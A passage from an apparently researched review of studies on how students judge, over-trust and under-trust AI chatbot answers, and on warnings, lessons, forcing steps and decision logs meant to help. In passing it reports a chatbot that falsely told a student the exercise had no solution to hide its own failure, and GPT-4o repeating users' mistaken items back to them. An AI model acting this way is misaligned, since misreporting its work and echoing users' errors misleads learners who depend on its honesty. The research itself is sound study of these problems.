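Pupils who said they already knew about a topic were worse at judging replies about it. Abdelghani and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the subject did not protect them. But the pupils only rated their own confidence and were not tested on what they knew, so the result may reflect overconfidence. Actual knowledge probably does help. In an earlier study, *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), students who knew enough physics judged ChatGPT's answers adequately, while those who knew less had trouble distinguishing a complete solution from an answer that contained no mistake but missed the main point.

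### Tutors and lay people given the same advice

If knowledge helps, people with training should be better at rejecting wrong AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people recruited online. Everyone first took a short course on effective praise, which means acknowledging something specific the student did, preferably an effort, instead of saying "good job". They then read remarks that tutors had written to a student and decided whether each was effective praise.

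They judged 20 remarks without help and 20 under each of four other conditions, in which GPT-4's verdict appeared alone or with some form of explanation. The researchers chose each set so that the AI was right about 16 remarks and wrong about 4. The table shows how people did without the AI and with its verdict alone.

| | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Errors where the AI is wrong, verdict hidden | 51.6% | 53.6% |
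| Errors where the AI is wrong, verdict shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Errors where the AI is right, verdict hidden | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Errors where the AI is right, verdict shown | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Overall accuracy, verdict hidden | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Overall accuracy, verdict shown | 70.3% | 74.2% |

People made mistakes on half of the remarks in the second row without seeing any advice, so that row is not a direct measure of overreliance. The AI's wrong verdicts added about 14 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and 22 to the lay people's. The remarks that the AI misjudged were also much harder for people than the rest, which the earlier arithmetic example did not allow for.

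The tutors followed the AI less than the lay people did, whether it was right or wrong. Per set, they made about 0.4 fewer errors on the 4 remarks that the AI misjudged, but about 1.2 more on the 16 that it judged correctly. Their scepticism therefore caused roughly three times as many errors as it prevented, and seeing the AI's verdict barely improved their scores. Neither group did as well as the AI alone, which scored 80%.

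Chen and colleagues describe this as experts underrelying on AI. However, the tutors, who were 22 years old on average, were no more accurate than the lay people when both worked unaided. Their training had apparently made them more confident in their own judgement on this task, but not more accurate. People who know more about the task might be right more often when they overrule the AI. The correct answers were also a matter of judgement. The two senior tutors who first labelled the remarks agreed well but not perfectly, and a third person settled their differences, so a participant who "wrongly" overruled the AI may sometimes have had good reason to.

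Adding a written explanation made people more likely to follow the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. It did not significantly improve their accuracy, and tutors spent about 10 seconds on each remark with an explanation, compared with 6 without. Students often check a chatbot's answer by asking it to explain, but this experiment gives them little reason to expect that the explanation will expose a mistake, since a model can also give plausible reasons for a wrong verdict.

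### Wrong answers and answers that replace practice

A chatbot can also harm learning when it is right, by solving the problems the student was supposed to practise on. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that provides evidence on both kinds of harm. The experiment involved nearly a thousand students in about fifty mathematics classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023.

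Each class had four 90-minute sessions. The teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades. The researchers varied only what students could use during practice. Some classes had their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. A third set had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints without revealing the full answer. Teachers had supplied it with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

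The scores below combine the textbook group's average with the estimated effect of each chatbot.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

With GPT Base, students did 48% better than the textbook group in practice and 17% worse in the exam. With GPT Tutor, they did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. Yet the GPT Base students did not think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor students thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

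The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports a test in which researchers sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. GPT Base answered correctly 51% of the time. Its reasoning was wrong in 42% of its answers, and in 8% it followed the right steps but miscalculated. Students may therefore have scored lower on the exam because they learned the chatbot's mistakes.

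To test this, the researchers compared problems where GPT Base often made mistakes with problems where it was reliable. If students had absorbed its faulty reasoning, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones it often got wrong. The chatbot raised practice scores by an estimated 36 percentage points on problems where it was always right, and lowered them by about 9 points where it always reasoned wrongly. The researchers found no clear sign that the faulty reasoning carried over to the exam.

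Their estimates roughly divide the average exam loss of 5.4 points into three parts. About 3.5 points would remain if the chatbot had made no errors, faulty reasoning adds about 1.2, and miscalculation adds about 0.8. (The sum differs slightly because the estimates come from separate analyses.) So around two thirds of the harm appears to come from answers that replaced practice. This division is very uncertain. The 3.5 points could be due to chance, and the data do not rule out a drop of 10 points on exam problems where the chatbot had always reasoned wrongly during practice.

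The students' behaviour supports the same explanation. Most GPT Base users just asked for the solution. They should have spotted arithmetic errors more easily than reasoning errors, since they had been doing arithmetic for years, but both kinds lowered their practice scores by about the same amount. This suggests they copied the answers without reading them closely. Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help with a step or offered their own attempt.

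Hints seem to have prevented the loss, but the experiment cannot confirm this because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. It gave hints, and it had the correct solutions. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed a chatbot that gave correct answers outright, and perhaps another that gave hints but sometimes got them wrong. Students who got hints also did no better than those who had only a textbook. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, that they had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions. The study also covered only one school and one subject, at a time when chatbots were new, and students took the exam immediately after practicing.

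Li's learners and the Turkish students may have been harmed in different ways. Li and colleagues found that undetected errors harmed learning, while Bastani and colleagues found little evidence that errors during practice carried over to the exam. One possible reason is that the Turkish teachers had just explained the topic, whereas Li's learners were getting much of their explanation from the chatbot. Another is that a student who copies only the last line of an answer doesn't read the explanation, and so learns neither the method nor any mistake in it.

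As chatbots improve, wrong answers should do less harm, but answers that replace practice could do more, because a more reliable answer gives a student even less reason to work the problem out. A June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning, according to FutureEd. Some researchers now classify a correct answer given too early as an error. *EduWild* (2026), an analysis of 900 real conversations with chatbots that teachers had set up, lists "answer dumping" as a failure, such as when a student pastes in a problem and gets back the full solution.

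### How real errors differ from planted ones

Researchers tend to plant mistakes that are clearly false and easy to score, but real mistakes are often messier. In one conversation from *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), a student had to repair a faulty piece of code, and the chatbot failed several times to produce a working version. It finally told the student that the original code had no fault and that the exercise therefore had no solution. This made the chatbot's failure look like a flaw in the homework, which a single false sentence in an otherwise sound reply doesn't do.

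Some real AI errors are also omissions. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) studied children who shared their screens with Google's AI while programming in Scratch, a language made of coloured blocks. Across 1,170 classroom cases, the AI tutor missed a child's mistake in 31.7% of them and pointed out a mistake that did not exist in 4.1%. Because the child had made no mistake in almost half of the cases, these figures imply that the tutor missed about two thirds of the children's mistakes. When a tutor approves a wrong program, the child would have to doubt her own work as well as the AI to notice the error.

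Students miss real errors as well as planted ones. In *Unreflected Acceptance* (2023), 39 participants with backgrounds in science and engineering used either ChatGPT or a search engine to solve physics questions. Those using ChatGPT often failed to recognise its wrong answers and largely copied and pasted. ChatGPT was much weaker then, so wrong answers were common enough to study without planting any.

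Leading models may now rarely make mistakes in school algebra, so experiments in such subjects have to plant errors far more often than real ones occur. Chen's participants got bad advice on one remark in five. The gap between planted and real error rates is smaller for weaker tools and harder tasks. Researchers at the University of Wollongong tested SmartTest, a chatbot that gave law students feedback on practice questions, and found inaccurate or misleading feedback in 40 to 54% of conversations about problem scenarios. For simple short-answer questions, the figure was 6 to 27%.

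How often errors occur may affect how well people spot them. Psychologists have studied this with visual search, in which people look at one picture after another and say whether a target is present. People miss more targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Airport screeners and radiologists show the effect too.

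People who rarely see a target start to require more evidence before they say one is there, and may also stop looking sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute missed targets mainly to drifting attention. A student reading her thirtieth correct AI answer in a row could easily fall into any of these habits.

Experiments with planted errors may make learners look more alert than they are at home. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When they mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and told the students after each one that it had contained a T, the students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays. The extra displays seem to have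 worked by making Ts appear more common. They helped much less with a different target that seldom appeared in them. If the same holds for chatbots, a learner who has found one planted error will become better at finding similar ones, but perhaps not at finding an unstated assumption or a misread graph.

Li's bonus, which students don't normally get for finding mistakes in their homework, may have had a similar effect. Experiments such as *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* have found that people detect rare targets better when finding them earns a larger reward.

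This comparison calls for caution because a person searching for a T knows exactly what it looks like, whereas a beginner in statistics may read a false sentence without recognising that it is false. The effect also depends on whether people get feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying diseased cells. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, but only if they received feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and began to count borderline cases as targets.

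Both overreliance and under-reliance on AI could occur in schools. A student who hands in AI answers and keeps getting full marks would gradually learn to stop checking them. Another, whose teacher has warned her that chatbots make mistakes but who never finds out which answers were wrong, might start to see errors in correct explanations.

Rare errors do less damage in total even if students miss a larger share of them. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong and a student misses 85% of the errors, so she believes 17 wrong answers. If a better chatbot gets only 2 wrong and she misses 95% of the errors, she believes about 2. Her lower detection rate matters most where a single mistake could do serious harm, such as a wrong dosage in a nursing course. Researchers could measure how the frequency of errors affects detection by giving some students one wrong answer in every five and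 others one in every fifty, and marking the work of only half the students in each group along the way.

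## Experiments with warnings and lessons before students use AI

In experiments with planted errors, most learners missed the mistakes, even when they could use a textbook or search engine. The easiest remedy is to tell students beforehand that AI makes mistakes. Many chatbots already display this warning, and a teacher can explain it in a few minutes. Researchers have tested both warnings and longer lessons in AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail and being able to apply that knowledge when using them. A fair test has to measure how often students reject correct answers (under-reliance) as well as how often they accept wrong ones (overreliance).

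### A text about ChatGPT's mistakes

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave Estonian students in their last year of school a text to read before they used ChatGPT's answers. About half of the students, chosen at random, read only a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The others spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write a good prompt and where ChatGPT fails. They saw screenshots of invented facts and wrong answers to number problems. They also read that ChatGPT sounds certain even when it is wrong, and that it may explain quantum physics correctly and then fail a simple logic problem. The text ended with advice to ask the same question several times, request the reasoning and check facts elsewhere.

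The students then worked on eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for younger pupils. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers had picked four right answers and four wrong ones that looked trustworthy at first. Students decided whether to use each answer, and those who declined it chose from four other options.

| | Full text (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) |
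|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Overall, the 36 students accepted wrong answers 52.1% of the time. The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the difference in the second is statistically significant (p = 0.025). Students with the full text made an average of 4.6 good decisions out of eight, and the others made 5.0.

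The study is too small to show that such texts don't reduce overreliance. Calculations from the published figures show that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 27 percentage points in the acceptance of wrong answers to a rise of 13. The increase in rejected right answers could be anything from 2 to 33 points. The researchers also excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the full text, which removed careless readers from only one of the groups.

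Students may have rejected some answers for reasons other than distrust. A student who declined an answer because she wanted to solve the puzzle herself counted as rejecting it. If the answer was right, she could no longer choose it, because the researchers had removed it from the options. The full text ended by reminding students that ChatGPT is no replacement for thinking, which may have encouraged some to try on their own.

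Some of the wrong answers were easy to catch. In one puzzle about a faulty scale, GPT-4o's working gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted the answer. Noticing a negative weight takes no algebra, so many of them probably didn't read the working closely. Even when students rejected a wrong answer, they found the right one only 22 times out of 69, compared with about 17 if they had picked at random from the four options.

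Puppart and Aru link overreliance to fast thinking because students who took longer over wrong answers accepted fewer of them. But students who took longer over right answers also rejected more of them, so slower students rejected more answers of both kinds. The text may have made students averse to ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this because students would then have accepted fewer wrong answers too, but they did accept slightly fewer, and the sample was small.

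Such an aversion would lead to worse decisions with a stronger chatbot. If the chatbot were right 90 times out of 100 and students accepted and rejected its answers at the same rates, those who had read only the introduction would make about 77 good decisions, and those who had read the full text would make about 62.

### A workshop with practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* describes a two-hour workshop at a French middle school that gave pupils practice in dealing with AI mistakes, which reading about mistakes does not. The pupils, aged 13 to 15, learned how LLMs produce text and why their answers can be incomplete or wrong, and discussed common problems in chatbot answers as a class. Small groups then received a goal and a first question for the chatbot. They predicted whether the question would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the reply, and reworded the question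 or asked another if necessary.

Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. The problems came from Abdelghani's earlier study, and the pupils had not practised them in the workshop. Each problem included a suggested question. The researchers had made half of these questions precise and half vague, without telling the pupils.

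| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Vague questions accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Precise questions accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Follow-up asked after accepting a vague question | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The trained pupils accepted clearly fewer vague questions than the other pupils did, and almost as many precise ones. This looks like better judgement rather than general suspicion, although the analysis could not confirm that the workshop affected acceptance of the two kinds of question differently. The trained group also scored higher on a combined measure of how well pupils told the two kinds apart, but that difference could be due to chance.

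The clearest change was in how pupils responded to an unsatisfactory reply. Many of Abdelghani's pupils had noticed that a reply was unsatisfactory but had not followed up, whereas the trained pupils asked for more. Trained pupils who followed up gave answers that scored about 5 points higher out of 20 than those who did not, but there was no such difference among untrained pupils. Perhaps the workshop taught pupils to ask better follow-up questions, but the researchers cannot check this because they did not collect the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy.

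Untrained pupils also gave worse answers, by about 4 points, when they replaced a precise question with their own than when they kept it. Trained pupils showed no such loss. A pupil who has only been told not to accept what she is given may remove the details that made the question effective.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole classes according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed in science ability. Their analysis did not account for the tendency of pupils in the same class to be similar, and the difference in final scores was only just significant (p = 0.04). They also excluded 27 pupils, roughly a quarter of those who attended the workshop, because they missed the test. Pupils in the other group had to turn up only once. If the less motivated workshop pupils stayed away from the test, the workshop will look more effective than it was.

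The pupils had AI throughout the test, so the scores measure how well they worked with a chatbot, not how much science they learned. Even with its help, both groups got little more than half marks. The workshop did not cover sycophancy or checking facts in outside sources, and most of the outcomes concerned vague questions, not false statements. A pupil who has learned to ask for more detail may get a more detailed answer that is still false. The researchers also found that pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes did not predict how they behaved.

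### When the mistake comes from the user

A chatbot's mistake sometimes starts with the user. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, 60 adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed the problem with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final ranking. The researchers compared the top six items with a ranking by experts.

On average, the top six items on people's first lists included about two that the experts had left out of theirs. For every four additional mistakes of this kind in a person's list, GPT-4o's recommendations contained about one more. The more of a person's mistakes GPT-4o repeated, the worse that person's final ranking was. For example, someone who overrates a compass in a desert might get back a list with the compass still near the top and take this as independent confirmation.

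Some mistakes are common, and GPT-4o might have made them without seeing anyone's list, which could explain part of this pattern. Rankings that GPT-4o produced on its own would have shown whether it did, but the paper reports none.

Halfway through the experiment, everyone watched a short video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. One group then watched a second video with five general tips for writing clear prompts. The other group learned to watch for signs that the AI was merely agreeing, to leave their own assumptions out of their prompts, and to ask for criticism and evidence. After this sycophancy training, the odds that GPT-4o would put a user's mistaken item at exactly the rank the user had given it fell by about three quarters relative to the other group. But GPT-4o still repeated as many mistaken items as before, and the trained users' final rankings were no better.

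The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may repeat a user's items even without any tendency to please, because words already in the conversation become more likely to come up again. If they are right, a request such as "criticise my list" makes the chatbot more likely to repeat what is on the list. A student could instead write her answer on paper, ask the chatbot the question in a new conversation, and compare the two. The training included similar advice, but the researchers have not yet analysed which participants followed it and whether they did better. The experiment also cannot show whether the general video helped, because both groups watched it.

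### Telling people to be sceptical

Students might find it easier to follow a simple instruction to be sceptical of everything. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such an instruction on 131 people in four experiments. Participants either sorted abstract shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples, or judged whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. They did the task once alone and once with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

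The researchers told all participants that the AI performed well but occasionally made mistakes. They encouraged one group to use the AI's advice. They told the other group that people often have good intuitions about such mistakes, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The instruction slightly reduced the benefit of right advice. On a scale where zero means guessing, right advice improved people's performance by 1.4 points in the sceptical group and 1.5 in the other. Wrong advice lowered performance by 0.64 points in the sceptical group and 0.68 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Only one of the four experiments showed an overall benefit from the instruction. Peters told TRR 318, the research centre behind the project, that the instruction "had hardly any impact on the use of advice".

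Participants reported less trust and more distrust once the advice's accuracy had fallen well below 75%, and these feelings did not recover when the advice improved. But their performance returned to its earlier level, which suggests they were using the advice much as before. A student who says she doesn't trust chatbots may likewise keep using their answers.

Scepticism may not have helped because people had no good way to act on it. In a pilot study, some never worked out the rules for sorting the shapes, and nobody could look up whether a face was real. Peters and Scharlau suggest that distrust may help only people who know the subject. Their comparison group had also heard that the AI made mistakes, so the experiments show that a stronger warning added little to a mild one, but not what happens without any warning.

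Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, compared a warning with no warning and found better results with the warning. Participants sorted images of invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells. After everyone had passed a practice round, an AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong about the ten that had one particular mix of cells.

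In the first experiment, 175 university students read different descriptions of the AI. Students told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the samples the AI got wrong, compared with 29% for students told nothing about its accuracy. Students given the same information in the form that 80% of its recommendations were correct misclassified 20%. The warning did not make students do worse where the AI was right. A second experiment, with 198 adults recruited online, tested a general statement that AI can be biased and make mistakes. Participants misclassified about 17% of the samples the AI got wrong with the statement and 30% without it.

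A third experiment repeated the second with new participants, and the benefit almost disappeared. While the AI was giving advice, warned participants made errors on 32% of the affected samples and unwarned ones on 35%. People who worked without the AI did so on only 4%, so both groups with the AI were following advice they could have seen was wrong. When the researchers switched the AI off, the rates fell to 15% and 24%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning kept people from adopting the AI's bias, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never had the AI. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the evidence for their conclusion is weak.

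All these warnings came before the task. A warning beside each answer may work better because people see it when they have to decide. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 American adults answer difficult questions themselves, then see advice from GPT-4o and answer again. For some participants, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On logic questions from a law school admission test, the reminder led people to follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. It didn't bring this improvement when people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a photographed jar. The reminder may have helped only with the logic questions because people could check an argument by rereading it, but couldn't count beans hidden behind others in a photograph.

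Bo and colleagues also cite *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, a classroom experiment by Bo, Kumar and colleagues in which disclaimers reduced students' overreliance on wrong guidance. But Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes. Each participant in their own experiment saw the message only four times, while a student who uses a chatbot every day would see it hundreds of times.

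In *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) told school students that the character in a mathematics program might make mistakes, and found that the students sought more help. The students may have been working more carefully, but seeking help more often does not show that they could recognise when the help was wrong.

### Why the results differ

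The experiments differed in how long the preparation took, what people practised and what the researchers measured.

| Study | Preparation | What people practised | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text, about 4 minutes | Nothing | More right answers rejected, no clear change for wrong ones |
| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | Workshop, 2 hours | Questioning a chatbot and judging its replies | Fewer vague questions accepted, more follow-ups, slightly higher scores |
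| *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* | Two short videos | Similar tasks, before the videos | Less exact copying of users' mistakes, no better final rankings |
| Peters and Scharlau | Instruction before the task | The task without AI | Slightly less benefit from right advice |
| Vicente and Matute | One or two sentences before the task | The task, until they could do it | Fewer wrong recommendations followed in two experiments out of three |
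| Bo and colleagues | Reminder with every answer | Nothing | More selective on logic, not on estimation |

Length does not explain the pattern, since a single sentence helped some of Vicente and Matute's participants while a four-minute text did not clearly help the Estonian students. Knowledge of the task may explain it better. Vicente and Matute's participants could all sort the samples, so a warning only had to make them look at the samples. The Estonian students had to solve a puzzle to be sure an answer was wrong, and often failed to. This explanation is conjecture, and it does not account for Vicente and Matute's third experiment, in which people had the same knowledge but the warning did little.

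The most obvious difference between the French workshop and the Estonian text is practice. The French pupils practiced judging a reply and asking follow-up questions, and they had a chatbot to do this with during the test. The Estonian students read that they should ask ChatGPT again and request its reasoning, but their test used a screenshot, so they couldn't follow that advice.

The two studies are easier to compare using a ratio from Bo and colleagues, which divides the share of right advice that people follow by the share of wrong advice they follow. A value of 1 means that they follow both equally often. The calculated ratio was 1.45 for the Estonian students who read only the introduction and 1.30 for those who read the full text. If precise questions count as right advice and vague questions as wrong advice, it was 1.19 for the untrained French pupils and 1.44 for the trained ones.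 General distrust seems to have lowered the ratio and practice in checking seems to have raised it, but both changes are uncertain.

The French pupils also had the easier task in one respect, since pupils can often recognize a vague question without knowing the science they may need to recognize a false answer. None of these experiments shows that this kind of practice makes students better at rejecting false answers. To find out, researchers could randomly assign students to spend the same two hours either hearing about AI errors or looking for them, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong answers.

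Until someone does, teachers can at least tell students what to check. In the Estonian test, comparing each answer and its working with the conditions of the puzzle would have exposed three of the four wrong answers. One contained the negative weight. Another used an age of 6 when the puzzle allowed only 3, 8, 12 and 14. In the third, a girl hugged nobody at a meeting of five people, although one of the others had hugged everyone else there. The right answers would have passed this check. The fourth wrong answer was about a man who thinks it is noon and believes his clock is five minutes fast. GPT-4o had the clock showing 11:55 instead of 12:05. Since 11:55 is a possible time, a student would catch that mistake only by working through the step herself.

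## Experiments that change the task or the tool

Most of the warnings and lessons described so far came before students saw the AI's answers. Researchers have also tried making students do something before they can accept an answer, and changing how the chatbot replies.

### Adding a step before people accept advice

Doctors often make wrong diagnoses because they jump to a conclusion, even though they know enough to reach the right one. Some hospitals counter this with checklists or a compulsory pause before the diagnosis. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick judgement and make the person think.

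Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 American adults photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace, but it picked the wrong one for a quarter of the meals. Some versions of the system showed the advice and an explanation at once. Others showed the advice only after people clicked a button, made their own choice, or waited 30 seconds.

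| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after an extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient chosen, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient chosen, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The extra step more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse on those meals than people without any AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was right about three quarters of the meals, so the figures imply that accuracy on the meals it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. The step seems to have reduced overreliance but caused some under-reliance. Clicking, choosing first and waiting did not differ significantly in their effects.

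### Writing a reason for each decision

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) made students write a reason for accepting or rejecting each AI suggestion. Students in a data science course at an American university had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using educational data to test a claim about teaching. The researchers then had GPT-4.1, an older model, generate four sound suggestions and four flawed ones for improving each proposal, with a different flaw in each flawed suggestion.

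| Flaw | What the AI suggested |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Support the hypothesis with an invented or misapplied theory and fictitious references |
| Missing context | Add a source of data that has nothing to do with the proposal |
| Invalid inference | Interpret the possible results in a way that does not follow from them |
| Wrong genre | Put the hypothesis after a long background section, which does not suit a proposal |

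The main comparison involved 129 students, assigned at random. Of these, 65 only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the other 64 also wrote a brief reason each time. Everyone saw a note that AI content can include mistakes.

| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Difference | 16 points | 45 points |

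Students who had to give reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions, and this held for each of the four flaws. They accepted slightly more sound suggestions, though that rise could be due to chance, so they did not become more suspicious in general. By contrast, the Estonian text about ChatGPT's mistakes mainly led students to reject more correct answers.

Another 62 students could accept all eight suggestions with one click, as many commercial chatbots allow, and 32% of them did. In the decision-only group, where students had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31% still accepted everything. Those students took a median of 53 seconds over all eight suggestions, compared with two minutes for the more selective students in their group. Among students who wrote reasons, 16% accepted everything, but the drop from 31% falls just short of statistical significance, so the evidence for better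 judgement comes mainly from the table above.

The reasons students gave were often shallow. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" or "extra evidence always nice", and some repeated the AI's claim that a change would improve the flow. Some correctly rejected every flawed suggestion with the comment "Not really necessary", which doesn't show that they had found the flaws.

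Only 14 of the 64 students questioned whether the invented theory was true. Twenty-four rejected it because it was irrelevant to their argument or contradicted it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. One asked, "why would I propose evidence that goes against that?" This student made the right decision, but would presumably also reject a real study that challenged the proposal. Students did better with the invalid inference, and 22 identified the faulty logic. They could find that flaw by rereading the suggestion, whereas checking a theory takes knowledge of the field or a search.

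It is unclear why writing such thin reasons helped. Explaining a decision may have made students notice what they did not understand, as research on self-explanation suggests. But the extra time spent writing may also have helped, or being asked for reasons may have made students suspect that something was wrong. Tao and colleagues doubt that suspicion was the whole explanation, because students still accepted the sound suggestions. To separate the effects of time and reasoning, they propose adding a group that writes something of similar length without evaluating the suggestions.

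The experiment probably exaggerates how many bad suggestions students accept in ordinary use, because half the suggestions were flawed. The activity was also ungraded, so students had little incentive to write careful reasons. The experiment did not measure whether the revised proposals were better.

### Decision logs

Some instructors in Australia already require written reasons as a main part of an assignment. Tao and colleagues describe their "decision log", in which students record whether they adopted each AI output and justify the decision in 50 to 75 words. An invented entry of that length might read:

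> I rejected the AI's suggestion to support my hypothesis with "delayed effort theory," for which it gave a 2014 article. I could not find the theory in our textbook or the article in the journal's online archive. I kept the study from week 3, which tested the same idea on first-year students. I also reworded my hypothesis, because the suggestion made me realize that I had not defined "effort."

A teacher can see from this entry what the student checked and changed. "Extra evidence always nice" gives a teacher almost nothing to assess. But reasons of this length for eight suggestions would total 400 to 600 words, while the proposals in the American experiment averaged 359, so logging every decision could easily take more work than the assignment.

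Nobody seems to have tested decision logs by themselves. Tao and colleagues cite a programme in which Saudi students of English logged their prompts, the AI's output and their reasons for using or rejecting it. The students' writing became more fluent and they rated their own critical thinking more highly, but the programme also taught them a whole method of working with AI, so the logs may not have caused these improvements.

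Universities also use logs with different questions. The University of Glasgow's *Student logbook / GenAI statement* (2024) suggests a detailed, structured log for first-year students and a reflective paragraph in later years. The prompts cover which tools a student used, for which tasks, and how she used the output. A student could answer them all honestly without having checked whether any of the output was true.

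Online Journalism Blog's *This is what happened when I asked journalism students* (2025) describes a lecturer who had students keep an annotated "AI diary". The lecturer reported that the diaries cited more literature, and showed a deeper understanding of it, than the critical evaluations of earlier years. The students also reportedly developed stronger story ideas and found better sources to interview. These are one teacher's impressions of different groups of students, and the diaries came with a good deal of structured AI use, which may itself have helped.

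### Writing first and seeing the AI's version afterwards

A student who has already written her own answer can compare it with the AI's. Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, tested having students answer before seeing the AI's answer, in a 2023 online graduate course on data manipulation. They showed 97 students a faulty program beside a correct one and asked them to write a hint that would help the faulty program's author find the mistakes without giving away the solution.

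The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group wrote hints alone, and another could view a hint from GPT-4 whenever they liked. The third wrote a hint, then saw GPT-4's hint and revised their own. The researchers deliberately kept GPT-4 hints of mixed quality and warned students that the hints could be wrong or incomplete.

| | Alone | AI hint on request | Own hint first |
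|---|---|---|---|
| Hints that found no mistake | 45% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Median time, first week | 11.1 min | 11.6 min | 27.7 min |
| Median time, second week | 10.1 min | 10.3 min | 12.7 min |
| Average score on a later test, out of 10 | 5.70 | 4.75 | 5.67 |

Students who wrote first and then used GPT-4 produced the best hints. Their hints were significantly better than those of students who worked without AI, but not significantly better than those of students who could see the AI's hint at any time, about a fifth of whom never looked at it. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that writing first and then using AI leads to better hints than not using AI, but only weak evidence that the order matters. Only 55 students were compared on the later test, so the differences there could be due to chance.

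Seeing the AI's hint also led about 39% of the students who wrote first to make harmful revisions to their own hints, sometimes alongside improvements. One student replaced a good hint, which asked whether the programmer was using the right column of data, with one that named the correct column. Another deleted a correct fix, possibly because GPT-4 had not mentioned that mistake.

Students in both AI groups rarely found mistakes that GPT-4 had missed. For instance, one program rounded its result to five decimal places although the assignment said not to, and most students with AI hints overlooked this. Comparing two answers exposes a mistake only if the answers differ on it, so students also need to check both against the question.

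### Shorter and more hesitant chatbots

Teachers can change the assignment, but developers can also change the chatbot. Li and colleagues had earlier found that learners reported few of a statistics chatbot's errors. In a 2026 quasi-experiment, the team shortened one chatbot's replies and made another always express uncertainty.

Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy. This makes sense because a gap between two steps is easier to find when fewer sentences surround them. But learners who got shorter replies did not consult other resources more often, which they might need to do to catch a false definition.

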